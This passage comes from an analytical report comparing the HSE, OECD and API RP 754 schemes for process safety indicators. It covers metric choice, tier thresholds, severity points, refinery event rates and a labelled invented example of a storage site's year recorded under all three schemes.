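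Dividing incidents by the number of changes makes quarters with different workloads comparable, but it can also hide a rise in the total. If four incidents follow 40 changes in one quarter and six follow 100 in the next, the rate falls from 10 per cent to 6 per cent even though there were two more incidents. The team would do well to report the count as well as the rate. Neither figure measures the OECD's first suggested outcome indicator, the extent to which changes follow the procedures. An engineer who makes a change without asking anyone will therefore go unnoticed unless the change causes an incident.

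For Step 4, the OECD advises companies to ask whether a change in the activity would be likely to change the outcome and, if not, to look for something closer to the outcome. The manufacturer's team interviews the writers and reviewers of change requests. The reviewers complain that many requests lack essential information and come back more than once, which leaves less time for the most critical ones. The writers complain that reviewers do not explain what they want.

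The plant manager orders training in how to analyse and document a change. The team then chooses three activities indicators: the percentage of people submitting requests who have had the training, the number of times the same request goes back for review, and the number of requests per reviewer.

In Step 5, the company decides how to collect and report the results. The manufacturer takes most of the data from software it already uses to track changes, and the co-ordinator sends the results to the team each quarter. The OECD wants reports to reach managers, safety officers and other employees who are responsible for acting on them. None of the seven steps requires the company to publish its figures.

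Step 6 comes after a year of data. Everyone concerned has had the training, and reviewers send back fewer requests. Incidents from changes have fallen but remain unacceptably high, and the number of requests per reviewer is almost the same. The co-ordinator explains that one of the reviewing engineers retired during the year and the company did not replace him. The others each had fewer repeat requests to read but more new ones.

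The OECD gives no numbers, but a made-up example shows how a steady average workload can hide the loss of a reviewer. Suppose five reviewers handle 200 new requests and 100 resubmissions a quarter, or 60 reviews each. A year later, four reviewers handle 200 new requests and 40 resubmissions, still 60 each. But each reviewer now handles 50 new requests instead of 40, and these may take longer to assess than corrected forms. The time saved by training has gone to covering the empty post.

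The plant manager assigns a junior engineer to the less critical requests, asks for requests to be classified by risk and makes the training annual. In Step 7, the team drops the training indicator, because training is now a condition of submitting a request. It adds an indicator on whether the procedures provide for the responsible person's approval before work moves to the next step. It also replaces the average number of requests per reviewer with the number for each reviewer.

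According to the OECD, the figure for each reviewer corrects the earlier failure. It would if most of the retired engineer's work had gone to one colleague, but if the four had shared it equally, as in the case above, each reviewer's figure would still be 60. Separate counts of new and resubmitted requests would show the shift either way.

By the OECD's own definition, a reduction in staff is a change that the company should review for risk. The manufacturer in its example lost a reviewer from the process it was monitoring, but nobody seems to have reviewed that loss, and the OECD does not point this out.

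### Choosing a metric

In the OECD guidance, a metric is the way a company measures an indicator. For example, "number of staff scoring above 75 per cent on a test" is a metric for staff competence. An annex helps companies choose a metric through questions about what they are measuring, how they will collect the data, what type of data this produces and what kind of metric they need. The annex describes the following kinds of metric.

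| Metric | What it gives | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Simple sum | A raw count, such as failed systems | Critical systems in which even a few failures matter |
| Percentage | A count divided by a total | Overall performance when the total often changes |
| Composite | A combination or breakdown of data, such as test passes among operators and among safety managers | Groups or sites that may differ |
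| Single threshold | A comparison with one tolerance | One defined action when the figure passes the tolerance |
| Multiple thresholds | A comparison with several tolerances | Responses that become stronger as results worsen |
| Simple trend | The same figure at different times | Following change where outside influences matter little |
| Trend indexed on a variable | A figure over time, adjusted for something such as production | Separating safety from an outside influence |
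| Trend indexed on a data set | Results over time for an unchanging group, such as the same employees | Surveys where staff turnover could alter the answers |
| Nested | The same data in two or more forms | Readers with different needs |

The last kind is useful when readers need different things from the same test data. Senior managers may want a trend that shows whether performance is improving over the years, while a safety manager wants a list of breaches that shows which result needs attention now.

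Whether an indicator is a sum or a percentage affects when anyone acts on it. The OECD notes that a threshold of two failures a quarter is 20 per cent of the systems at a company that tests ten, but 2 per cent at one that tests 100. A threshold of 2 per cent rises with the number of systems tested. At a site with 500 systems, it would allow ten failures before a manager heard of any, which is too many if each system is the last defence against an explosion.

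A percentage would mislead the formulator in a different way. The firm wants to know whether incidents caused by poor procedures are becoming rarer, and it considers reporting them as a share of all incidents. If they fall from eight out of 20 to four out of ten, the share stays at 40 per cent even though their number has halved, so the formulator uses the raw count. The manufacturer was right to divide by changes because each change is an opportunity for the failure to occur. Other incidents are not opportunities of this kind, so the formulator was right not to divide by total incidents.

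The OECD says that any variable a company uses to adjust a trend should affect safety results without being affected by safety. Its example is production, since a sharp fall in output could by itself explain a fall in incidents. Production does not always meet this condition, because a serious leak that closes a unit for two months also reduces output. Dividing incidents by the lower output then overstates the incident rate for the rest of the site.

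The warehouse hires a university professor as a consultant to rate how far its policies and procedures take account of hazards, from 1 to 5. The OECD warns that the gap between one rating and the next is not constant, so companies should be cautious about treating ratings as scores. An average can also hide the worst cases. Ten procedures rated 3 have the same average as five rated 1 and five rated 5, but the second set includes five that ignore hazards entirely. A count of the low ratings would show the difference. The consultant also helps to design the new hazard assessments and then rates their effect, a problem the OECD does not mention.

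### When the indicators disagree

HSE and the OECD give different advice about a control whose two indicators conflict. If the activities look good but the outcome is poor, HSE first suspects the control. The OECD tells the company to examine the activities indicator, which may be too far removed from the outcome or too loosely defined. If the activities look poor but the outcome is satisfactory, both suspect the indicator, but the OECD adds that the poor work may not have led to an unwanted outcome yet. The OECD's advice is safer here because it gives managers a reason not to dismiss the warning.

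Neither rule would have been enough for the formulator. Every operator it asked knew about the new procedures, yet the number of incidents barely changed. Spot checks showed that operators did not always follow the procedures, but the health and safety manager had to interview them to learn why. Some new procedures conflicted with existing ones, and others relied on instruments that the firm had not installed on every tank. Operators had worked around these problems to meet production demands, and almost all the incidents involved those workarounds.

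Activities indicators are meant to help explain such results, but they cover only what someone thought to include. The formulator had not asked whether its tanks had the instruments its procedures assumed, and the manufacturer had not asked whether anyone had left the review team. In both cases the figures showed a problem, and someone who knew the work explained it.

A good result on an indicator can also go out of date. After six months, the warehouse reports that its new assessment methods cover 100 per cent of its types of hazard. By the end of the year, it has agreed to store materials that the original assessment did not cover, so the figure is below 100 per cent. It then has its contracting staff identify new materials that should trigger a fresh review. If it had stopped using the indicator at 100 per cent, it might have missed the gap.

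### From the interim version to the 2008 edition

The OECD published its *Guidance on Safety Performance Indicators* in 2003. According to the title page, testing was planned for 2003 to 2004 and a revision for 2005, but the revision did not appear until 2008. Its main changes were a new chapter on the seven steps, a split from one volume into two (one for industry, the other for authorities and communities), a separate chapter for emergency services and more advice on metrics.

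The chapter on the seven steps borrows closely from HSE, and its Step 4 repeats HSE's three questions for choosing which activities to measure. The new chapter was clearly needed, because the interim version offered a long list of possible indicators and kept its examples of how to apply them in an annex. The 2008 edition takes the three businesses through every step.

The pilot was small. The OECD names 15 people who commented on the interim version, from Canada, Finland, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States, though the list may not be complete. Only four came from industry, and most of the others worked for public authorities, including the British police and fire services, whose comments prompted the chapter on emergency response. Comments from so few people could show where the text was confusing or incomplete, but not whether companies that used the indicators had fewer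 accidents.

Four of the 15 also joined the group that revised the text. The OECD lists people from government, industry and local communities in that group but, unlike in the 2003 group, none from trade unions or environmental organisations.

### Indicators for regulators and emergency services

The OECD's *Guidance on Developing Safety Performance Indicators for Public Authorities and Communities/Public* (2008) recommends that the authorities overseeing hazardous sites use the same method to measure their own work, which neither HSE's method nor the OECD's volume for industry covers. Its topics include staffing, land-use planning, permits, inspections, enforcement and accident investigation. It also has a separate part for emergency response personnel and a section on the special concerns of elected officials. In the 2003 version, the topics for communities included obtaining information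 about local risks, taking part in planning decisions and joining the debriefing after an accident.

Inspections can illustrate this, though the example here is not the OECD's own. Suppose an inspectorate aims to find serious weaknesses before they cause accidents. One activities indicator could be the share of planned inspections completed, and 48 out of 50 would look excellent. Another could be the share of ordered corrections that inspectors have gone back to check. If they have checked only 12 of 40, the other 28 weaknesses may remain even though nearly all the planned inspections were done.

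An outcome indicator for the same target might count serious incidents whose cause was present but missed at the last inspection. Such incidents should be rare, so the count would have the same weakness as a company's count of explosions. The inspectorate would also be judging its own mistakes, so a reliable figure would require an outsider to compare the old inspection reports with what investigators later found.

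## API RP 754: counting releases by severity in four tiers

API RP 754 divides events into four tiers, drawn as a pyramid with the rarest and worst at the top. API fixed the definitions of the releases in the top two tiers, so that two refineries with the same leak should report it in the same way. Companies write their own indicators for the two broader tiers below, whereas HSG254 and the OECD guidance let them decide which failures to count throughout.

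| Tier | What it covers | Who defines the indicators | Who sees the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases of greater consequence | API | The public |
| 2 | Releases of lesser consequence | API | The public |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems | The company | Employees; neighbours if the site chooses |
| 4 | Operating discipline and management system performance | The company | Employees; neighbours if the site chooses |

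API's *Guide to Reporting Process Safety Events* (2022) gives the third edition's definitions of Tiers 1 and 2, which companies used to report their 2025 events. The cost thresholds below therefore predate the fourth edition's adjustment for inflation.

### From a leak to a tier

Classification starts with a loss of primary containment, an unplanned or uncontrolled release of any material from the tank, pipe or vessel meant to hold it. Even non-toxic, non-flammable materials such as steam and compressed air count. A spill counts even if the wall around the tank catches all of it, because the wall is secondary containment.

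The release must also come from a process, a term API uses broadly enough to include storage tanks and wastewater plants. API excludes office fires, emissions within permit limits, and road tankers that are neither connected to the plant nor serving as storage. It also excludes slips and falls unrelated to a release. In an example from CCPS, a worker's fall from a ladder in a process unit counts only if a chemical release caused it.

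The company then checks what the release did. Meeting one of the tests below is enough, and the company counts each release once, in the higher tier it reaches.

| Test | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Injury to an employee or contractor | Death, or an injury that causes days away from work | Any other recordable injury, such as one that needs more than first aid |
| Harm to anyone else, such as a visitor or neighbour | Death or hospital admission | No test |
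| Effect on the community | Officially declared evacuation or order to shelter indoors | No test |
| Fire or explosion | Direct cost of at least $100,000 | Direct cost of at least $2,500 |
| Unignited release | At least the Tier 1 threshold quantity within one hour | At least the Tier 2 threshold quantity within one hour |

Steam has no threshold quantity, so a steam leak that hurts nobody is not counted in Tier 1 or Tier 2. If the same leak scalds a fitter who then misses a day's work, it is a Tier 1 event.

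Direct cost covers repairs, clean-up and disposal, but not lost production or fines. A fire that burns $90,000 worth of cable and shuts a unit for a month is therefore a Tier 2 event, even if the shutdown costs millions. Excluding lost production is reasonable for a measure of physical damage, but it makes the tier a poor guide to what an event cost the company.

Under API RP 754, an officially declared evacuation of the neighbourhood puts a release in Tier 1, even if the evacuation was only a precaution. A precautionary evacuation of the site's own workers does not by itself put a release in Tier 1 or Tier 2, so supervisors can clear a unit early without adding to the count. However, a company has a small incentive to hesitate before asking the fire service to evacuate nearby streets as a precaution, because that does add to the count.

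### Threshold quantities

A release that hurts nobody and doesn't ignite can still count as Tier 1 or 2 if it is large enough. API RP 754 sorts materials into eight categories by hazard. Most categories have four threshold quantities, one for each combination of tier (1 or 2) and location (indoors or outdoors).

| Category | Material | Tier 1 outdoors | Tier 1 indoors | Tier 2 outdoors | Tier 2 indoors |
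|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Most toxic materials to inhale | 5 kg | 0.5 kg | 0.5 kg | 0.25 kg |
| 5 | Flammable gases | 500 kg | 50 kg | 50 kg | 25 kg |
| 6 | Highly flammable liquids, such as hexane | 1,000 kg | 100 kg | 100 kg | 50 kg |
| 8 | Strong acids and bases, among others | None | None | 1,000 kg | 500 kg |

A leak of 300 kg of hexane from a pump within an hour is a Tier 2 event outdoors and a Tier 1 event inside a building. API sets lower threshold quantities indoors because vapour collects there, people are closer and they have fewer ways out. Kelly Keim of ExxonMobil, vice-chair of the committee that drafted the standard, said in Chemical Processing's *Process Safety* (2017) that the second edition cut the indoor Tier 1 quantities from half the outdoor figure to a tenth. Modelling had shown that the smaller amount could have similar consequences even in a well-ventilated building.

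The table has no Tier 1 quantity for strong acids, so a spill of 50 tonnes of concentrated sulphuric acid is a Tier 2 event unless it meets one of the other Tier 1 tests, such as injuring someone badly enough to miss work.

The one-hour limit keeps the count to sudden releases. A pipe that leaks 40 kg of hexane an hour for a day loses 960 kg but never reaches the Tier 2 threshold of 100 kg in any one hour. If nobody knows how long the leak lasted, CCPS tells companies to assume one hour, which makes it a Tier 2 event. The leak's classification therefore depends on whether the site had instruments that could show when it began.

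A company's choice of units can also move an event from one tier to another. For liquids such as hexane, the Tier 1 threshold is 1,000 kg or seven barrels. Seven barrels of hexane weigh about 730 kg, so an 800 kg spill would be Tier 1 for a company that works in barrels and Tier 2 for one that works in kilograms. API acknowledges that the units are not exactly equivalent and tells each company to choose one and keep to it. This makes each company's figures consistent over time but leaves a small difference between companies.

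Even fixed definitions need much interpretation. The standard has an annex of about 100 worked cases, most of them prompted by users' questions, and API describes it as perhaps the part users value most.

### Relief valves and flares

A pressure relief valve opens when the pressure in a vessel rises too high and lets material out before the vessel bursts. The discharge is unplanned, so API treats it as a loss of primary containment. But if every large discharge counted, a company's record would get worse even when its valves worked as intended.

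API's solution is to require two things. The discharge must reach the threshold quantity within an hour, and it must also have at least one of four effects:

- liquid falls to the ground with the vapour, which API calls rainout
- material reaches a potentially unsafe location, for example where flammable vapour could form at ground level
- workers shelter or evacuate for more than precautionary reasons
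- authorities protect the public, for example by closing a road, even as a precaution

The same rule covers discharges by automatic safety systems, emergency venting by operators and emissions that exceed a permit. The company measures the quantity at the relief device but judges the effects where the material reaches the air, which may be after it has passed through a flare. If a valve sends 3,000 kg of hexane vapour to a flare that burns it cleanly, the event is in neither Tier 1 nor Tier 2, even though the quantity is three times the Tier 1 threshold. The event would be Tier 1 if liquid hexane carried over and fell to the ground beside the flare.

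A location can be unsafe even when nobody is there. API makes an exception for places where the hazard is known and the company controls access, for instance with a barrier and warning signs. A company can therefore keep a discharge out of the count by fencing off the area in advance. This protects people but doesn't make discharges less frequent.

The drawback is that a plant whose relief valves open every week can report no Tier 1 or Tier 2 events. Each opening means that pressure exceeded its normal limits and the plant was relying on one of its last defences. API leaves companies to record these openings in Tier 3, which the public does not normally see.

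### Severity points

A Tier 1 event has a minimum size but no maximum, so a spill of 1,000 kg of hexane counts the same as one of 100,000 kg. The third edition therefore requires companies to give each Tier 1 event a severity score. The drafting committee considered requiring the score in the second edition, but according to Keim the proposal did not pass and the score stayed optional.

The company awards points in five categories and adds them up. The table leaves out API's provisions for harm to wildlife.

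| Points | People | Fire or explosion damage | Release in an hour | Community | Off-site clean-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recordable injury to a worker | $100,000 to $1 million | 1 to 3 times the Tier 1 threshold | Shelter or evacuation under 3 hours | $100,000 to $1 million |
| 3 | Worker misses days of work, or a third party needs more than first aid | $1 million to $10 million | 3 to 9 times | Shelter over 3 hours, or evacuation of 3 to 24 hours | $1 million to $10 million |
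| 9 | One worker dies, or a third party is admitted to hospital | $10 million to $100 million | 9 to 27 times | Evacuation of 24 to 48 hours | $10 million to $100 million |
| 27 | Several workers die, or a third party dies | $100 million or more | 27 times or more | Evacuation over 48 hours | $100 million or more |

Suppose a pump seal fails outdoors and 4,000 kg of hexane runs onto bare ground within an hour without igniting. A contractor breathes the vapour and misses two days of work. The fire service tells neighbours to stay indoors for two hours, and the off-site clean-up costs $150,000. The release scores 3 because it is four times the threshold, the injury scores 3, and the community impact and the clean-up score 1 each, for a total of 8.

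The release score counts only material that escapes secondary containment. If a wall around the pump had held the liquid and only 600 kg had evaporated, the release would score zero and the total would be 5. The event would still be Tier 1, because the tier depends on how much left the pump.

API says that a higher score does not mean a worse event and that points in one category are not equivalent to points in another. That is hard to reconcile with adding them up, since the total counts the death of one worker the same as $20 million of fire damage. The scale also stops at 27 points in each category, so an explosion that kills two workers scores the same for harm to people as one that kills 15. Readers would do better to look at the points in each category than at the total.

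### Tiers 3 and 4

Tier 3 covers events in which something went wrong without causing a Tier 1 or Tier 2 release. The examples API (2012) gave in a statement to a CSB hearing were a process that goes outside its safe operating limits, a demand on a safety system, an inspection that finds a pipe or vessel outside accepted limits, and a leak too small for Tier 2. Tier 4 covers how well a company carries out its safety work. API's examples include whether staff close safety actions, complete training and emergency drills on schedule, and inspect safety-critical equipment when due.

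Problems with one corroding pipe can count in all four tiers. Technicians fall behind with thickness measurements, which lowers a Tier 4 indicator. They then find that the pipe's wall is thinner than the permitted minimum, which is a Tier 3 event. If the company leaves the pipe in service and it leaks 20 kg of hexane in an hour, that is another Tier 3 event. A leak of 300 kg in an hour would be Tier 2, and one of 2,000 kg would be Tier 1.

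Companies must have indicators at every tier, but they choose their own for Tiers 3 and 4. The second edition added detailed guidance on these two tiers because several companies' experience with them had shown a need for it. It includes ten sample Tier 4 indicators, each with a definition, a calculation, a suggested frequency and a note on possible unintended consequences. These notes are useful because, for example, a company that tracks how quickly staff close safety actions may find that they close actions before finishing the work.

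The boundary between Tier 3 and Tier 4 is unclear. API puts inspection results that show a defective pipe in Tier 3, but it puts the results of checks on safety-critical equipment in Tier 4, and a pipe may well be safety-critical. CCPS says that no defined line separates the tiers. The storage site in HSG254 had the same difficulty with failed alarm tests. API responded by quoting the sociologist Andrew Hopkins, who called the choice between "lead" and "lag" "ultimately of little consequence" as long as the indicators measure whether the controls work.

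The more important difference from HSG254 is that API wants indicators at every tier, chosen to suit the company's hazards and management systems, while HSE wants a pair of indicators for every critical control. A refinery could therefore meet API's basic requirement with no indicator for its control of plant changes if, for example, its Tier 3 indicator covered relief valve openings and its Tier 4 indicator covered training. API's guidance on selection may steer the refinery towards a better set.

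### Why only Tiers 1 and 2 go to the public

API argues for limiting public reporting because figures from different companies can be compared only if everyone uses the same definitions. API could write such definitions for releases because a kilogram of hexane is the same everywhere. Plants differ too much in their processes and safety systems for a common definition of, say, a demand on a safety system. A plant with three alarms on a tank may record more alarms than a plant with only one, because it is better protected.

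This is a good reason not to rank companies on Tiers 3 and 4, but a weaker reason to withhold the figures from people who live beside a plant. They could learn something from whether that plant's overdue inspections were rising, without comparing it to any other. A stronger argument for withholding the figures, which API does not make in its 2012 statement, is that publication could discourage honest recording. An operator may be less willing to log a near miss if it will appear in the local newspaper.

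RP 754 requires each site to give its employees and their representatives the figures for all four tiers every year. The site must also make a summary of Tiers 1 and 2 available to the local community and emergency officials, and it may add Tiers 3 and 4.

At the national level, API planned to move from industry totals for 2012 to results for named companies for 2014. Its summary of US refining for 2011 to 2025 still contains only industry totals, so someone who lives near a refinery cannot look up that refinery there, though the company may publish its own figures elsewhere. The summary also lacks severity scores, so a reader cannot tell a year of small spills from a year with a major explosion.

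### Who wrote the standard, and who left

On 20 March 2007 the CSB recommended that API and the United Steelworkers, the main union for US oil and gas workers, write the standard together. Its investigation of Texas City had found that the industry had no standard indicators of proven value, and that companies and sites reported almost nothing to the public about process safety. The CSB wanted leading and lagging indicators for nationwide public reporting, further indicators for individual sites, and a committee that included labour, government, environmental groups and scientists as well as industry.

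API began work in May 2008. In *Process Safety Performance Indicators for the Refining & Petrochemical Industries*, written for the same CSB hearing, Keim (2012) listed the committee's members as 11 refining companies, two chemical companies, five associations, an engineering firm, an academic centre, the CSB itself and three unions (the Steelworkers, the International Chemical Workers Union Council and the Teamsters).

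All three unions withdrew on 4 August 2009, eight months before ANSI approved the standard. Keim's slides give the date but not the reasons. The unions had held three of the committee's 24 places, and the companies held 13. The committee then finished the standard without the union that the CSB had asked to develop it jointly with API.

At the 2012 hearing, API listed labour organisations among the groups on the committee and did not mention that they had left. It said it had made extensive efforts to recruit a broad membership and was seeking more varied and more international participants for the second edition.

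The CSB closed its recommendation to API on 25 October 2022, more than 15 years after issuing it, with the status "acceptable alternative action". It accepted that the standard contained the indicators it had asked for, and that the committee had met ANSI's requirements for openness, balance, due process and consensus. Its reservation was about the committee's membership, which it noted was voluntary. It listed regulators, community leaders, environmental groups, scientific disciplines and other industries with experience of indicators as missing. It did not list unions, and it assessed the Steelworkers' response to the recommendation separately.

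The CSB was also generous about the indicators. It had asked for both leading and lagging indicators for public reporting, and it concluded that RP 754 identifies both. Yet the two tiers that API considers suitable for public reporting count only releases that have already happened, which makes them lagging in HSE's terms. Calling them leading because a small release can warn of a larger one would make almost any event short of a disaster a leading indicator. The recommendation sought public evidence of whether companies were looking after their controls, and Tiers 1 and 2 do not provide it.

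### Rates per 200,000 hours worked

A large refinery will usually have more leaks than a small one, so API converts counts into rates:

Tier 1 rate = (number of Tier 1 events ÷ total hours worked) × 200,000

Companies calculate the Tier 2 rate in the same way. The 200,000 hours are roughly what 100 people work in a year. The total hours worked include contractors' hours but not hours spent on major construction projects, which could swell the total for a year or two and make the rate look better. Companies may multiply by 1,000,000 instead if they use that figure for their injury rates.

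API chose hours because companies already have the figure, it has some connection with harm, and it applies to every kind of plant. The committee also considered the quantity of material processed and the Dow Fire and Explosion Index, which scores a unit's hazards, but decided that neither offered the same balance of these advantages. Keim reports that when the committee revisited the question for the second edition, hours gave substantially the same results as the other options.

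That finding may hold for the whole industry in ordinary years, but hours worked are a poor measure of how much could leak. A company that automates its control room cuts its hours but keeps the same pipes, so its rate rises if the number of events stays the same. A long maintenance shutdown adds contractor hours, which lowers the rate unless the work causes more events.

*754 performance metrics*, from the trade association American Fuel & Petrochemical Manufacturers (AFPM), shows how large the effect can be. Hours worked at participating US refineries fell from 335 million in 2019 to 250 million in 2021. Tier 1 events fell from 102 to 96, but the rate rose by 26 per cent, from 0.0608 to 0.0768. Refineries may have become worse at containing material for each hour worked, but a reader who saw only the rate would not know that the number of serious releases had fallen slightly.

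### What companies have reported

API's latest figures cover 2025, when 26 companies took part. Their 92 refineries had 94 per cent of the capacity that API surveys.

| Year | Companies | Refineries | Tier 1 events | Tier 1 rate | Tier 2 events | Tier 2 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 19 | 75 | 165 | 0.1232 | 359 | 0.2681 |
| 2012 | 21 | 78 | 106 | 0.0749 | 315 | 0.2226 |
| 2013 | 23 | 80 | 100 | 0.0711 | 315 | 0.2240 |
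| 2015 | 31 | 95 | 147 | 0.0952 | 290 | 0.1878 |
| 2016 | 32 | 96 | 84 | 0.0548 | 260 | 0.1695 |
| 2019 | 28 | 99 | 102 | 0.0608 | 264 | 0.1574 |
| 2021 | 28 | 96 | 96 | 0.0770 | 219 | 0.1756 |
| 2024 | 27 | 94 | 90 | 0.0654 | 234 | 0.1699 |
| 2025 | 26 | 92 | 77 | 0.0574 | 182 | 0.1356 |

For 2011, API's own table has a Tier 2 rate of 0.2861 and its chart has 0.2681. The counts and hours support the chart.

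The 2025 rate of 0.0574 means one Tier 1 event for about every 1,700 people working for a year. The average refinery had fewer than one Tier 1 event and about two Tier 2 events. API warns that the number of such rare events will fluctuate from year to year without any real change in safety, so it publishes five-year averages. Chance could easily explain the fall of 13 in Tier 1 events between 2024 and 2025. The fall of 52 in Tier 2 events is harder to explain by chance, though one such change in 14 annual comparisons would not be surprising.

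API reports that its rolling averages have fallen by about a third since 2012 and have levelled off in recent years. The size of the fall depends on the starting year. The 2012 average covers only 2011 and 2012, because API had no earlier data, and 2011 had the highest rate in the series. Companies were still learning to classify events then, and Keim's slides describe 2011 as a year for validating data. Since 2015, when API first had five full years of data, the Tier 1 average has fallen by 26 per cent, from 0.0882 to 0.0655. The latest figure is higher than the 2020 average of 0.0606.

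Changes to the definitions also make it harder to compare years. The second edition, published in April 2016, raised the Tier 1 cost threshold for fires and explosions from $25,000 to $100,000, which moved some events to Tier 2. Tier 1 events fell from 147 in 2015 to 84 in 2016. Reclassification alone would have raised Tier 2 events by the same number, but they fell by 30. Something else, such as better control of leaks, chance or another change in the rules, must have reduced the total.

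AFPM's published figures for petrochemical plants end in 2022, when 21 companies with 144 plants reported 72 Tier 1 events, a rate of 0.0672. The refining rate that year was almost the same, at 0.0682.

The International Association of Oil & Gas Producers (IOGP) applies the same two tiers to drilling and production. For 2024, IOGP (2026) reported 188 Tier 1 and 725 Tier 2 events from 48 companies, or 0.08 and 0.29 per million hours worked. When converted to API's scale of events per 200,000 hours, the Tier 1 rate is about a quarter of the rate at US refineries. The two industries may need very different numbers of people for the same amount of equipment, so the lower rate does not show that drilling and production are four times safer.

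Companies submit data to IOGP voluntarily, and IOGP's *Safety performance indicators* (2026) warns that the data do not necessarily represent the whole industry. The total of 188 omits three more fatal Tier 1 events in 2024 because the companies involved had not taken part in that data collection. For 2025, IOGP's *Safety Directorate Reflections* (2026) reported a flat Tier 1 rate and a higher Tier 2 rate. Another issue of *Safety Directorate Reflections* noted that deaths from process safety events fell in 2025 while the number of Tier 1 events stayed the same, and that those events could easily have killed more people. Deaths alone would therefore have suggested an improvement that the Tier 1 count did not support.

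### Do the lower tiers predict the higher ones?

Small and large events will rise and fall together only if they have the same causes. The pyramid encourages managers to believe that reducing small events will reduce large ones, which may be true but needs evidence. For example, a refinery that replaces leaky gaskets on hundreds of small pipes will have fewer Tier 3 leaks, but it will be no less likely to overfill a tank.

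API's annual figures allow a rough check of whether Tier 2 gives early warning of Tier 1. If it did, the Tier 1 rate should tend to rise after the Tier 2 rate rises. Between 2012 and 2025, the Tier 1 rate moved in the same direction as the previous year's Tier 2 rate in only four of 13 cases. From 2013 to 2015, the Tier 2 rate fell each year while the Tier 1 rate rose. This is weak evidence against a link, because much of the annual movement is chance and a warning at one refinery would disappear in a total for more than 90. But the national figures don't support using Tier 2 to forecast Tier 1.

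IOGP's data on causes offer some indirect support for Tier 4. Companies choose the causes of each Tier 1 event from a standard list. In 2021 they most often chose inadequate maintenance, inspection or testing (50 times), followed by inadequate design, specification or management of change (33 times). Tier 4 indicators commonly cover inspection and management of change, so companies that use them are monitoring areas that often contribute to Tier 1 events. This does not mean the indicators would have given a warning, because an inspection done on schedule can still miss corrosion.

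A proper test would check, across many sites, whether those with worse Tier 3 and Tier 4 results in one period had more Tier 1 and Tier 2 events in the next. This is difficult because API lets companies define their own indicators, so "demands on safety systems" may not mean the same thing at one site as at another. Differences in how fully sites record near misses would also distort the results.

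CCPS teaches companies to test individual Tier 3 and Tier 4 indicators for their "leading value", which avoids the problem of different definitions. But a refinery with two Tier 2 events a year would wait a long time for enough events to run a test. It could more easily compare a Tier 4 figure with a frequent Tier 3 event, for example by checking whether small leaks increase in the months after inspections fall behind. If they did, the refinery would know that the Tier 4 figure predicts small leaks, but not whether it predicts large ones.

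Any such test also has to allow for how managers respond to the indicator. Suppose overdue valve tests rise in March and the plant manager brings in extra technicians, who clear the backlog in April. No valve fails. An analyst who later compares overdue tests with releases will find a rise in overdue tests with no release after it, and the indicator will look useless because the manager acted on it. To avoid this mistake, the analyst would also need a record of what managers did after each warning.

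## The same year at a chemical storage site recorded under all three schemes

The records in this section are invented. They describe one year at a site like the storage company in HSG254. The same records go into all three schemes, so any difference between the three reports comes from the schemes.

The site has two tank farms and 40 high-level alarms, each of which should sound when a tank is nearly full. Employees and contractors worked 400,000 hours, about a year's work for 200 people. Two leaks occurred:

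- In March a seal on a tank's outlet pipe failed, and 1,400 kg of hexane ran into the bund, the wall around the tank, within an hour. It didn't ignite and hurt nobody. API's Tier 1 threshold for hexane outdoors is 1,000 kg.
- In August a hose at the road tanker gantry leaked 60 kg of hexane, less than the Tier 2 threshold of 100 kg.

Investigators found the same cause both times. A supplier had switched to a rubber that hexane attacks, and the site had accepted it without a review.

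Technicians tested all 40 alarms during the year, and three failed to sound. Ten of the alarms need two tests a year and the rest need one, so 50 tests were due. Technicians did 46 of them (92 per cent) on time and finished seven of ten alarm repairs (70 per cent) on time. The site's managers had set a tolerance of 95 per cent for both.

The OECD guidance and RP 754 leave some choices to the site. This site has picked two OECD topics, maintenance and accident reporting. Under RP 754, it counts small leaks in Tier 3 and reports its alarm figures in Tier 4.

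| Record | HSG254 report | OECD report | RP 754 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 kg of hexane into the bund | Lagging, inspection and maintenance: 2 leaks, including the hose | Outcome, accident reporting: 2 leaks with the same cause, including the hose | Tier 1: 1 event, 0.5 per 200,000 hours, severity score 0 |
| 60 kg of hexane from a hose | Included above | Included above | Tier 2: 0; Tier 3: 1 small leak |
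| 3 of 40 alarms failed on test | Lagging, instruments and alarms: 3 | Outcome, maintenance: 7.5% failed | Tier 4: 7.5% failed |
| 46 of 50 alarm tests on time | Leading, instruments and alarms: 92%, outside tolerance | Outcome, maintenance: 92% | Tier 4: 92% |
| 7 of 10 alarm repairs on time | Leading, instruments and alarms: 70%, outside tolerance | Outcome, maintenance: 30% late | Tier 4: 70% |
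| Site has a system for testing alarms | No figure | Activities, maintenance: yes | No figure |
| Who receives the report | Senior managers | Managers and others who must act on it | Employees see all tiers; neighbours see Tiers 1 and 2 |

The full HSG254 report would also cover the site's other controls.

The alarm figures belong in Tier 4 because Keim's examples for that tier include the results of checks on safety-critical equipment. The site could have reported only training figures in that tier and left out its alarms.

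The severity score is zero because it counts only material that escapes the bund. About 300 kg of the hexane evaporated, well below the Tier 1 threshold, and the rest stayed inside. But API defines secondary containment as an impermeable barrier, and the bunds around groups of tanks at HSE's storage site are made of earth. If the earth lets hexane through, the bund does not count as secondary containment and the score is 1.

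### How much one Tier 1 event proves

The site's Tier 1 rate is 1 ÷ 400,000 × 200,000, or 0.5. The rate for US refineries in 2025 was 0.0574, so the storage site looks nearly nine times as bad. But a site this size can only report rates in multiples of 0.5. If it had the same underlying rate as those refineries, it would average 0.115 Tier 1 events a year and have at least one in about 11 per cent of years.

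These figures assume that events happen independently and at a steady average rate. The chance of seeing no events in a period is then e^(−m), where m is the number expected in that period and e is about 2.718.

Suppose the storage site's true average is 0.2 Tier 1 events a year. The expected number over five years is one, and the chance of none is e^(−1), or 37 per cent. If the true rate doubles, the expected number is two, and the chance of none is e^(−2), or 14 per cent. Five years without an event are therefore only about 2.7 times as likely at the unchanged rate as at the doubled one. A director who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should be 73 per cent sure after those five years that the rate had not doubled. It would take about seven and a half years without an event to establish with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 0.4 a year.

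The director could instead wait for events and investigate if three occur within five years. The table compares that rule with two based on alarm tests. Under the first, the director investigates if six or more of the 40 alarms fail in a year, and under the second, if tests find 21 or more failures in five years. The figures are based on an assumed normal failure rate of 7.5 per cent, as in the invented year, and one counted test of each alarm a year.

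| Rule | Chance of a false warning if nothing has changed | Chance of a warning if the failure rate has doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more Tier 1 events in five years | 8% | 32% |
| Six or more alarm failures in one year | 8% | 57% |
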